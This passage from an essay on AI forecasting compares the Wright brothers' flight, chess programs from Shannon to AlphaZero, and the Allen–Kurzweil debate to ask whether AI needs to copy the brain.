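The engine produced 12 horsepower. By this estimate the Flyer could barely have flown, yet it made four flights on 17 December 1903, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet. In a letter three weeks later, now held by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Wilbur wrote that its quick rise from the ground showed it had power to spare. The most likely explanation is that the propellers were more efficient than the brothers claimed. Modern tests of copies found efficiencies above 75 percent, which lowers the power needed to about 10.8 horsepower. In another letter to Chanute, in 1905, Wilbur estimated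 that a flying machine could weigh at most about 75 pounds per horsepower at thirty miles an hour, which would mean the Flyer needed ten horsepower.

The Flyer needed between ten and twelve horsepower, and small improvements mattered a great deal. If its propellers had been only 50 percent efficient, roughly what the brothers' comparison implies for Maxim's and Langley's, it would have needed about sixteen horsepower and couldn't have kept flying.

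The Wright brothers' first powered airplane was barely controllable. On its first flights, in 1903, it pitched up and down until it hit the sand. In 1904, on a field near Dayton, the brothers found that their machine sometimes tipped over in a turn whatever the pilot did. They solved this only in September 1905, and called the result a practical flyer.

### What they copied, dropped and did not understand

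| Feature of a bird | What the Wrights did |
|---|---|
| Outstretched wings, curved from front to back | Copied, by way of Lilienthal's studies of birds |
| Twisting the wing tips to balance | Used, whether or not birds gave them the idea |
| Constant correction by a skilled flyer | Copied, with the pilot doing the work |
| Flapping | Dropped for two propellers |
| Feathers | Dropped for cloth over a wooden frame |
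| A flat tail behind the wings | Moved to the front, with upright rudders added at the back |
| Springing into the air and perching | Dropped for a sixty-foot rail and skids |
| Growing and healing | Dropped, since the brothers built the machine and repaired it themselves |

The Wright brothers could not have built most of the bird features they left out. The Flyer did not need to heal as a bird does because the brothers could repair it, which took them two days after a bad landing on 14 December 1903. On 17 December, a gust damaged it so badly that they made no more flights that year.

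They also used some effects they couldn't explain. Lilienthal had found that the air's push on a curved wing leans forward of the perpendicular, which reduces drag, and the Wrights confirmed it with a spring scale. At 13 degrees, a perpendicular push would have given their 1901 glider about 24 pounds of drag from the wings alone, but they measured 23 pounds for the whole machine, including its frame and wires. No one knew for certain what keeps a soaring bird up either, although Wilbur was almost sure, correctly, that it was rising air.

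In 1903 physicists had plenty of theory about moving fluids, but very little of it helped a wing designer. They had completed the general equations for fluids with friction, the Navier–Stokes equations, by the 1840s, but nobody could solve them for a wing. The simpler theory without friction predicted that a body moving steadily through air would meet no resistance. In Germany, Wilhelm Kutta had published a calculation of the lift on a thin curved plate in 1902, but the Wrights worked without it. Ludwig Prandtl explained in 1904 how friction acts in a thin layer of air next to a surface. In 1906 Nikolai Joukowski published a general formula that connects lift with the way air circulates around a wing. Prandtl's theory of complete wings, published in 1918 and 1919, explained why long, thin wings had done so well in the Wrights' wind tunnel. Air leaks around the tips of any wing from the underside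 to the top, and a long, thin wing loses less power to this leakage.

The Wrights knew how a wing's lift would vary with its area, speed and angle, but they didn't know why. Their tables were enough to design an aeroplane, and most of the theory that explained them came over the following sixteen years.

### Whether the engine decided the date

Kokotajlo argues that engine power per kilogram is the key variable, and illustrates this with a graph of engines. His argument implies that flight had to wait for light engines and came soon after they arrived. On this view, insights like wing twisting decided only who flew first. We can test this against the other machines of the time. Most of the figures for Maxim and Ader come from a survey that Chanute (1904) read to a scientific meeting thirteen days after the Flyer flew. The weight per horsepower of Maxim's engine comes from Chanute's *Conclusion*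 of 1894, and the figures for Langley are the ones historians usually give.

| Machine | Horsepower | Engine weight per horsepower (pounds) | Total weight per horsepower (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 363 | 8 | 22 |
| Ader, 1897 | 40 | 7 | 27 |
| Langley, 1903 | 52 | 4 | about 15 |
| Wright, 1903 | 12 | up to 17 | about 62 |

The Wrights' engine had to carry more than twice as much weight per horsepower as the engine in any of the other machines, yet theirs was the machine that flew under control.

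Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor working in England, spent about $100,000 on a steam-driven machine weighing 8,000 pounds. He ran it along a track with a second set of rails above to keep it from rising too far. At 36 miles an hour the air carried its full weight. On the last run it pushed up so hard that it tore away about a hundred feet of the upper track, and it broke when it dropped to the ground. Clément Ader's machine, which the French War Department paid for, balanced so poorly in tests that the army stopped funding it.

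Langley is a less clear case. His full-sized *Aerodrome* fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Flyer flew. Chanute mainly blamed the launching gear, and the *Aerodrome* never got far enough to show whether a pilot could control it. But Chanute also thought the machine was very frail, and he wrote that Maxim, Ader and Langley had all failed because their machines lacked stability. Langley's pilot had no gliding experience, whereas the Wrights had made thousands of glides before they added an engine.

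Wilbur had already said in 1901 that engines were light enough and that balance was the missing piece. The Flyer's own numbers support him. Without its engine, it weighed about 550 pounds with its pilot, and it had one horsepower for every 62 pounds or so. Suppose the engine weighs e pounds per horsepower and the rest of the machine stays the same. Then:

total weight = 550 ÷ (1 − e ÷ 62)

The Flyer's total weight comes to roughly 750 pounds with the Wrights' own engine, which weighed about 17 pounds per horsepower. At the 8 pounds per horsepower of Maxim's engine, the total falls to about 630, so a small engine as light for its power as his would have made the Flyer easier to build. The lightest steam engines that Chanute could find in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, which brings the total to about 17,000 pounds. The true figure would be higher still, since a heavier machine needs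 bigger wings, which add weight of their own. The Flyer was therefore impossible with the engines of 1890 but probably possible by 1894.

This partly supports the claim that engines determined when powered flight began. Cayley had described the basic arrangement of an aeroplane in 1809, and for the next eighty years no engine could have made it fly. But after engines became good enough, another nine years passed before the first powered flights and eleven before a practical machine. Better engines could also make up for poor design, as Maxim's did in lifting his machine, while the Wrights' better wings and propellers let them use a poor engine. So flight did not become possible at any single power-to-weight ratio.

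The best evidence that somebody else would soon have flown is Alberto Santos-Dumont's 1906 flight near Paris, with an engine about four times as powerful as the Flyer's. His machine was clumsy, and French pilots learned to bank properly in turns only after Wilbur flew in France in 1908. The French work was also influenced by the Wrights. When Chanute visited Paris in April 1903, he found the French turning from balloons to aeroplanes and planning to repeat some of the American gliding experiments. Without the Wrights, short hops would probably have come within a few years of 1903, and controlled flight some years later than it did. For a forecast of the right generation, insight affected little besides who flew first. Forecasting the date to within five years would also have required knowing about control.

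The missing knowledge of balance was cheap to get. The Wrights paid for their experiments out of what they could afford for recreation. Gliders need no engine, and Cayley had sailed an unpiloted one down a hill by 1809, so a patient person could have learned a good deal about balance long before a suitable engine existed. Few people tried, and Lilienthal, who tried hardest, got only five hours in the air. Anyone who expected aeroplanes at once in 1894, because Maxim's engine already outperformed Chanute's estimate for a bird's muscles in steady flight, would have been about a decade early.

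## How chess machines won without copying human players

Chess is the clearest early case of machines surpassing people at a mental task without doing it the way people do. Chess programmers had to choose which parts of a strong player's thinking to copy, much as the Wrights kept some features of the bird and dropped others.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) before anyone had run a chess program on a computer. He picked chess partly because it has exact rules and an exact goal, and partly because most people believed that playing it well took thinking. A machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

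### Searching every line or only the promising ones

Shannon's design has two main parts, a scoring formula and a search. The formula adds up the values of each side's pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn) and adjusts for things like weak pawns. The search looks ahead, assuming that each side will play its best move. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best reply, White's moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the move that leads to +1.

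Shannon called a search of every line to a fixed depth "type A", and a search of only the promising lines "type B". A typical position allows about 30 moves, so a type A search that looks three moves ahead for each side must score 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. Shannon rounded this to a billion. Even at a millionth of a second per position, which he thought very optimistic, the machine would take more than 16 minutes for each move. By contrast, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked a chess master to think aloud about a position, the master considered 44 positions in all.

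Type B is closer to what the master did. If a program kept only the three most promising of the thirty moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead for each side would mean searching 3⁶, or 729, positions. It could look nine moves ahead by searching about 387 million positions, roughly half of what type A needs for three. But it may throw out a good move, because a strong sacrifice often looks bad at first.

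Shannon expected type B to play much better, but he thought the strategy should suit the computer rather than copy people for the sake of it. He considered computers fast and accurate but bad at recognising familiar patterns, so he thought they should calculate more than a person does.

Programmers later found a way to skip positions and still choose a move as good as the one a full search would pick, called alpha-beta search. In Shannon's example, the program first works out that one of White's moves guarantees +1. It then looks at another move and finds that Black has a reply leading to −7. Since this is already worse than +1, the program can drop the move without checking Black's other two replies. With luck, it scores only five of the nine positions. In a search three moves deep for each side, looking at the best moves first would cut 729 million positions to about 54,000. Real programs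 can't order moves perfectly, so they save less.

According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A, though they still search some lines more selectively than others.

### Botvinnik's attempt to program a master

Mikhail Botvinnik was an electrical engineer who held the world chess championship for most of the years from 1948 to 1963. From 1970 he worked on a program, later called PIONEER, that was meant to choose moves as a master does. Reznitsky and Chudakoff wrote in 1990 that it represented a position as chains, groups of pieces with paths towards a goal.

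In 1982 the Soviet Chess Federation invited Ken Thompson, whose machine Belle was then the computer world champion, to Moscow. Friedel (2020), a chess journalist who went with him, recalls that Botvinnik's team couldn't show them the computer or the program, but explained how it found a famous bishop sacrifice that Botvinnik had played in 1938. Thompson then gave them a position from a 1913 game that Alexander Alekhine had won by sacrificing his queen. Friedel quietly removed a white pawn, which turned the sacrifice into a losing blunder. Botvinnik noticed, but his programmers worked through the position with pencil and paper and said their program would definitely find the sacrifice in under two minutes.

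Hans Berliner, who built chess programs at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* (1994) that no complete game by Botvinnik's program PIONEER had been published in more than twenty years. In 1989 the organisers of the computer world championship offered Botvinnik a paid trip and a computer a hundred times faster than his own, but he refused. Berliner also found that one of the program's published analyses included a line in which White captures the black king, which is illegal.

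Berliner was a rival and plainly angry, but Friedel's account supports him on the main point. Another team in the same city had written KAISSA, a traditional brute-force program that won the first computer world championship in 1974, so a shortage of computers can't fully explain Botvinnik's failure. Friedel notes that a chess program on a phone now finds the 1938 sacrifice in less than a second.

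This is still weak evidence that copying masters could never work, because it's unclear whether Botvinnik's team ever had a program that could play a full game. Berliner wanted programs to play in a human style, but he thought Botvinnik relied on plans without enough search to find their flaws. Berliner estimated that a program would have to be twenty pages long to judge one of Botvinnik's positions correctly without search, while searching about twenty more positions would probably settle it. Chess has many thousands of such situations.

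Shannon had seen why copying human players would be laborious. A person can learn a general pattern from one or two examples, but a programmer must spell out every exception to it. A master uses thousands of patterns and can describe only some of them.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The machine consisted of thirty computers, each with sixteen special chess chips. It examined an average of 200 million positions a second, two hundred times the speed Shannon had called very optimistic. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) put Kasparov's speed at two positions a second.

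Deep Blue's designers did copy people's knowledge of what makes a position good. Their slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, list among their aims building in every scoring term from chess books and adding terms to deal with every known weakness of computers. The team tuned much of this by hand, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The slides and *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), by the chips' designer, Hsu, both describe chip speed as secondary. Yet Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, attributed half a century of progress in computer chess mainly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimisation. They doubted that this progress had much to do with artificial intelligence, which is close to the second reaction Shannon predicted.

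Deep Blue needed both a good scoring formula and a deep search. It used human judgement about positions but searched for them in a different way from a human player, much as the Wright Flyer had curved wings like a bird's but didn't flap them.

Deep Blue also shows that the claim that engineers can surpass nature without copying it is little help in predicting when they will. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were right that a machine could beat the best human player, but Deep Blue did so thirty-nine years later.

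### AlphaZero

Twenty years after Deep Blue, the AI company DeepMind built a program called AlphaZero and gave it the rules of chess but no human games, opening moves or piece values (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero started by playing at random.

AlphaZero uses a neural network, a large formula whose numerical settings change during training. The network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and a value between −1 and +1 that predicts the result. AlphaZero then trained in a loop:

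1. Before each move, the program runs 800 short searches from the current position. They favour moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that the program has seldom tried.
2. It chooses its move at random, in proportion to how often the searches tried each one, and plays both sides until the game ends in a win, draw or loss.
3. It adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the searches' choices, and its predicted value moves closer to the actual result.

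The adjustment in step 3 tries to make this quantity small:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (+1, 0 or −1), v is the predicted value, π is the share of searches that tried each move, and p is the network's probability for each move. The last term discourages very large settings. Suppose a position has only two legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 10 and 90 percent, but 80 percent of the searches try the first move and 20 percent try the second. The middle term is then about 1.86, and it falls to 0.50 if the network learns to give 80 and 20 percent. Because the searches look ahead, they usually choose better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating them. A better network then makes the searches better.

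Training took nine hours and 44 million games. It was that fast only because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to train the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to play all the games.

AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics objected to the conditions, including the fixed minute per move and how little memory Stockfish had. DeepMind answered most of these complaints in 2018 with a 1,000-game match, where AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

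| Player | Positions examined per second | Source of its judgement about positions |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, 1997 | about 2 | Study and experience |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | Chess books and hand tuning |
| Stockfish, 2017 match | 70 million | Features that people designed, with weights tuned partly by computer |
| AlphaZero, 2017 match | 80,000 | Games against itself |

In 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about one-nine-hundredth as many positions per second, a measure that would have seemed an obvious key variable for chess in 1997. AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position, so it still used a lot of computation, but it evaluated positions better, which made up for its slower search, as the Wright brothers' better wings and propellers made up for a poor engine.

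AlphaZero shows that a machine can resemble human players without imitating them. Silver and colleagues called its selective search arguably more "human-like", since it concentrates on promising lines as Shannon's type B does. AlphaZero also found all twelve of the openings that people play most often without copying them from people. The most likely explanation is that the openings are good and both people and AlphaZero found them.

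Chess programs today are far stronger than any person. Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since 2020.

### Sutton's general lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the kind of trial-and-error training AlphaZero used), drew a general conclusion from cases like these. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of more computation have won in the end, by a large margin. He has in mind mainly search and learning. His explanation runs as follows:

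1. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, and it improves quickly.
2. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper. Over slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more of it becomes available.
3. The built-in knowledge does little to help the program use the extra computation, and may get in the way.
4. A simpler method that can use it overtakes the program.

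Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recalls that most chess researchers were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov, because they had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game. Deep Blue is a more awkward example for him than AlphaZero, because Deep Blue's designers put in as much chess knowledge as they could.

Sutton's essay also answers the brain-complexity argument. He agrees that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, but concludes that researchers should stop trying to write them down and instead build methods that can discover them. The flight argument suggests that a machine may not need the brain's complexity, whereas Sutton allows that it may need a great deal of complexity, so long as training can supply it. AlphaZero's programmers never had to describe good chess, because its network learned to judge positions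 through play.

Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people had still played a part in these successes. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summarises his case: search and learning work only because of human ingenuity in designing them. For most machine-learning problems, Brooks wrote, someone has to design a particular network before learning goes well.

The human design in AlphaZero went into the learner and its view of the board, and hardly any went into how to play well. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the network to the grid of the board and scaled the randomness in its play to the typical number of legal moves. They also gave it the rules, which let it simulate future positions without error. But when they encoded moves as a plain list instead of a grid, the results were almost the same and training was only slightly slower.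 They used nearly identical settings for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

Brooks is therefore right that computation was not enough, but his objection doesn't refute Sutton's advice against building in "how we think we think." The disagreement matters more for AI timelines, because if progress needs new designs as well as cheaper computation, forecasters can't predict dates from the growth in computation alone. Sutton didn't say how much skill a given amount of computation produces, which researchers later tried to estimate for language models with scaling laws.

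### Where chess stops being a guide

AlphaZero could learn from 44 million games because a computer could play each one exactly by the rules and score it with certainty. Few jobs can be practiced this way. A hospital can't treat the same patient a million times to find out which treatment works, and a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision turned out well. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, didn't use the rules in its search and instead learned to predict what moves would lead to. But it still learned from board games and video games, which a computer can run quickly and score exactly.

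Deep Blue's skill also carried over to almost nothing else. Its chips generated chess moves and its scoring terms described chess positions, so it couldn't have played draughts. PIONEER never showed that it could play chess well, but according to Google Arts & Culture it helped to plan maintenance at power stations.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that had learned chess couldn't play shogi.

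DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson keeps proving right but asks how far it extends beyond problems that resemble search and learning. General intelligence, for example, has no agreed score to train against. Deep Blue showed that a machine could beat the world chess champion without being able to think about other things, though it had been natural to suppose otherwise. To do most paid work by AlphaZero's method, engineers would need a reliable score and a fast simulation for each job, or a system that could carry what it learned from one job to the next.

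## Allen and Kurzweil on the complexity of the brain

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves answered Ray Kurzweil in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. Kurzweil expects a "singularity" by 2045, when machines far more intelligent than people will make change too fast to foresee. Allen and Greaves thought that faster computers would not bring this about, because they believed that creating the software required a much deeper understanding of the brain. They also complained that a program able to play excellent chess could not use its skill in any other game.

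### Three routes to the software

AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and Allen and Greaves saw three ways to get the software:

1. Scientists could work out in detail how the brain produces thought.
2. Engineers could duplicate a brain by scanning one and running a model of it on a computer.
3. AI researchers could build something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

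They expected none of these to succeed by 2045, largely because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more."

The brake acts directly on the first route. It slows the second because a scan shows only how the parts of a brain are arranged, and building a working model also requires knowing how each part behaves. The third route, building from scratch, doesn't itself involve studying brains, but Allen and Greaves thought it still depended on the first because AI researchers would need the same knowledge. "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software", they wrote in a passage collected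 by knoxa in *Existential risk from AI*.

The neurologist Steven Novella had described a similar brake, with made-up numbers, in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). In his example, each further 1 percent of improvement is ten times as hard as the last, and researchers' tools double in power every two years. The tools take about 6.6 years to become ten times as powerful, so each percent takes that long. Progress is steady even though the tools improve exponentially, and getting from 80 to 100 percent takes more than 130 years. Reading the human genome was different, because the last tenth was no harder than the first. A project like that will finish in about seven years if it has done 1 percent of its work and its total doubles every year.

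It is hard to know in advance whether growing complexity will slow progress on a problem. AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how fast brain science or AI was progressing, or of how far either had to go. Novella's example of such a slowdown was speech recognition, where accuracy had almost stopped improving. Within a few years, neural networks trained on far more recorded speech cut the error rate sharply. The slowdown had come more from the methods than from the problem itself.

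### Simulating a bird and flying

Allen and Greaves used a bird to explain why the second route would be slow. To simulate how a bird flies in various conditions, they wrote, "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient" (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*). Programmers would also need to know how everything works together.

Allen and Greaves were right that brains are hard to simulate, and the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is good evidence for this. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

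Simulating a bird is a different task from flying. The Wright brothers needed their wind-tunnel tables, but they didn't need to know how a buzzard's nerves and shoulder muscles work together. A full simulation of a buzzard would have been much harder to produce than the Flyer, and it would not have enabled them to fly.

Another of Allen's comparisons has the same weakness. According to an article on Innovation Toronto, he told Forbes that engineering the brain was like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine. The blacksmith would certainly fail to copy the engine, but he could have built a glider from wood and cloth.

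A simulated flight moves nobody, but a simulated chess player can win real games, and a complete working simulation of a brain would presumably do the brain's intellectual work. The second route would therefore lead to human-level AI if anyone could finish it. But this shows only that simulating the brain is sufficient for AI, and Allen and Greaves needed to show that understanding the brain was *necessary*. They argued at length that such understanding would come slowly, but mostly assumed that AI required it. Under Kokotajlo's two-part test, an objector must establish both claims.

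In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) disputed the assumption, arguing that people can use scanning technology to model and simulate systems they do not understand. The worm is evidence against his claim about scanning. His more general point, that builders may not need to understand what they build, turned out to be important for the third route.

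### Kurzweil on principles

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine later that month. He argued that engineers find the principle behind a natural process and then apply it in their own way, as aviation did with Bernoulli's principle that pressure falls where a fluid speeds up. Similarly, he said, someone building an artificial pancreas only needs to know how the cells release insulin in response to sugar. A pump can then do the same without a simulation of every part of every cell.

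This is close to the flight argument, and the pancreas is a good example. The history of aviation fits less well, because Daniel Bernoulli published his principle in 1738, about 165 years before the Wrights flew, and they built their aeroplane without relying on it.

Kurzweil, like Allen and Greaves, expected people to learn how the brain works and then build machines on the same principles. They disagreed about how long the learning would take. Kurzweil thought scientists would understand the brain's basic principles by about 2030.

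### From 800 million bytes to 25 million

Part of Kurzweil's confidence came from the size of the human genome. Allen and Greaves had written that evolution and environmental factors had individually refined every structure and circuit in the brain. Kurzweil replied that this was impossible, because the genome could not hold that much design information. He had made the argument for years. The biologist PZ Myers quoted a 2010 press report of the arithmetic when he attacked it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*:

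1. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA.
2. Each can be one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million.
3. Much of the genome is repetitive. Removing the repetition without losing anything leaves about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
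5. At 25 bytes a line, this is about a million lines of computer code.

Step 3 is the weakest. In *One Half an Argument* (Edge, 2001), Kurzweil put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, and in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* he gave a range of 30 to 100 million. Compression cannot reduce the human genome to any of these sizes. The best programs for compressing DNA shrink it by only about a fifth, to roughly 600 million bytes.

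Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the human genome, while the rest can change without much harm. A tenth of the genome's 750 million bytes is 75 million, so Kurzweil's total is about the right size, though he gave the wrong reason for it.

Kurzweil's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by his estimate, 100 trillion connections. Recording which neuron a connection leads to takes about 4.5 bytes, so a full list would take some 450 trillion bytes, 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. The genome therefore can't specify the brain's wiring one connection at a time. Most of the wiring must come from general rules of growth, from chance and from experience.

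### What the genome leaves out

Myers thought the whole calculation was mistaken because the genome, in his view, does not contain the brain's design. He compared the genome to data and said that the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control how fast cells multiply by acting on other proteins that respond to nutrients. Biologists learned this from experiments and could not have worked it out from the sequence.

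Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome. He wanted to study brains directly, and was using the genome only to show that their design is simpler than it looks. He added that the brain's structure is highly repetitive. In the cerebellum, which helps control movement, a module of four types of neuron is repeated about ten billion times.

In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) denied that the size of the genome limits anything. He argued that if a seed of information starts a process that keeps adding information, measuring the seed doesn't tell you how complex the result can be. Similarly, counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show that the software running on it must be simple.

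Information theory can settle part of this. One standard measure of a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. A program of a few hundred characters can print a billion digits of pi, so by this measure the digits are simple, however disorderly they look. A process that runs by fixed rules can't add complexity of this kind beyond what went into it. For the brain, the limit is roughly:

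complexity of the brain ≤ genome + fertilised egg + laws of chemistry + experience + chance

Kurzweil's sum includes only the first term. Myers was right that there are others, but interactions between cells don't create information simply by being numerous and complicated. The information has to come from somewhere on the right-hand side. Myers's example of the chip shows this, because programmers wrote the software and put it there.

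Experience is probably the largest of the extra terms for the brain. Novella argued that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also rejected the idea that one could describe a module and then say "repeat a billion times", because each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

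Kurzweil accepted that experience adds a great deal of information, but replied that AI systems can learn too. This is his best reply because, as Sutton later argued, training can supply complexity that nobody has to design. The genome suggests that the design of a learner can be fairly short.

Myers also objected to Kurzweil's dates, an objection Kurzweil's arithmetic doesn't answer. He said Kurzweil had given no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning. He pointed out that a penny in a savings account also grows exponentially but won't make anyone a millionaire in twenty years.

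### A short description can be hard to find

Suppose that 25 million bytes is enough to describe a learner as good as the human brain. The number of possible files of that length is about 1 followed by 60 million zeros, so knowing that the right one is among them helps very little in finding it.

Chess is a smaller case of the same difficulty. Its rules fit on a page, and a short program would play perfectly if it could search every line of play to the end. That search would take too long to finish, so nobody knows what perfect play is. AlphaZero had to play 44 million games against itself just to become very good. Something with a short description can therefore still take an enormous amount of work to obtain.

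The genome's language also matters. The blogger ewjordan (2010) asked why going from DNA to protein to neuron would let a short string of DNA produce intelligence more easily than flexible computer code could. Part of the answer is that DNA lists a protein's amino acids in order, and physical forces fold the chain into shape, so the genome doesn't need to encode the folding steps. A program that copied the process would have to calculate the folding, so a description that is short for a cell could be long or very slow to run on a computer.

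In 2010, Myers mentioned protein folding as a problem that scientists had not solved. He correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein's sequence and get back a complete description of what the protein does. But in late 2020 AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could. It had learned from the known shapes of other proteins and did not simulate the movement of atoms during folding, so its programmers obtained the cell's result without copying the cell's process.

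### Brette's objection to calling the brain a computer

In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues for taking the brain's biology seriously. He thinks engineering terms such as "code", "computation" and "reverse-engineering" have misled brain science, because no engineer made the brain. He prefers to see the brain as a self-organised, developing community of living things.

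Brette agrees with Myers about the genome. He writes that it specifies proteins and constrains how the body develops, but contains no map of the brain, even at the level of whole brain areas. He also objects to saying that evolution programmed the brain, because programming means writing instructions with a goal in mind and evolution has no goal. Its changes are random and usually unspecific. For example, a change might make the whole brain larger.

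Brette then considers whether the brain could program itself. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that a network of simple artificial neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right strengths for its connections. Brette argues that this doesn't make brains universal computers, as some people think, because a heap of transistors can also compute anything if somebody wires it correctly, and the heap isn't a computer. The connections in a brain change through its own biological processes, with nobody outside to set them, and a cat can't use those processes to program itself to play chess.

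Brette's objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read off the brain's "software", but much less of one for the flight argument. An artificial network has what he finds missing in the brain, because engineers stand outside it and adjust its connections to suit a goal they have chosen. Even if he is right about brains, these networks would work just as well. The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe make the stronger claim that no mathematical model could match what the brain does.

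### The forecast in 2026

Allen and Greaves wrote that the best medical programs of 2011 contained extensive knowledge of the body but couldn't infer that a tightrope walker would have a good sense of balance. In the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, one commenter suspected that by the time a machine could make this inference, human-level AI would not be far off. Ordinary chatbots now make it immediately.

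The chatbots' builders wrote no rule about tightrope walkers and had no deep theory of cognition to work from. They trained large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, and then trained them further on people's judgements and on tasks with checkable answers. The code that defines such a network is short, but what the network learns takes up far more space. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable settings, which take up about 350 billion bytes, or 14,000 times Kurzweil's figure for the design of the brain. Kurzweil described roughly this division between a short design and a great deal of learning, but the chatbots' design didn't come from scanning brains.

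Brain science did contribute some old and simple ideas to AI. Artificial neurons go back to McCulloch and Pitts, and the layout of the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, a year after the article, was based partly on studies of the cat's visual cortex from around 1960. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes what these ideas leave out, including the many kinds of neuron and the molecules that control them on precise timescales. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, told the magazine that the brain is "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe." That may well be true, but AI researchers have built machines that converse and write software without reproducing most of that complexity.

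Allen and Greaves's predictions about the first two routes have held up much better. Neuroscientists still have no detailed account of how the brain produces thought. Scientists have mapped all the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, but the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away". Allen and Greaves expected neuroscience to help AI, but AI now also helps neuroscience. AI tools trace neurons in microscope images, and coding agents let neuroscientists specify a model in hours instead of months, according to The Transmitter's *Theoretical neuroscience*.

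Allen and Greaves's main claim, that the singularity is not near, has also not been disproved. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Marcus argues that no one has yet built such a machine. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is nineteen years away, so Allen and Greaves could turn out to be right that it will not happen by then.

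The reason Allen and Greaves gave for doubting Kurzweil's date has held up less well. They expected the complexity brake to hold back AI research as it held back brain science, and for the past fifteen years it hasn't. A defender could reply that present methods will stall before they reach human level, and that only a better understanding of the brain will provide what they lack. That might happen, but the defender would have to name the missing ability, not just point to the brain's complexity, and explain why training can't produce it.

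## Kokotajlo's comparison of aircraft engines with neural networks

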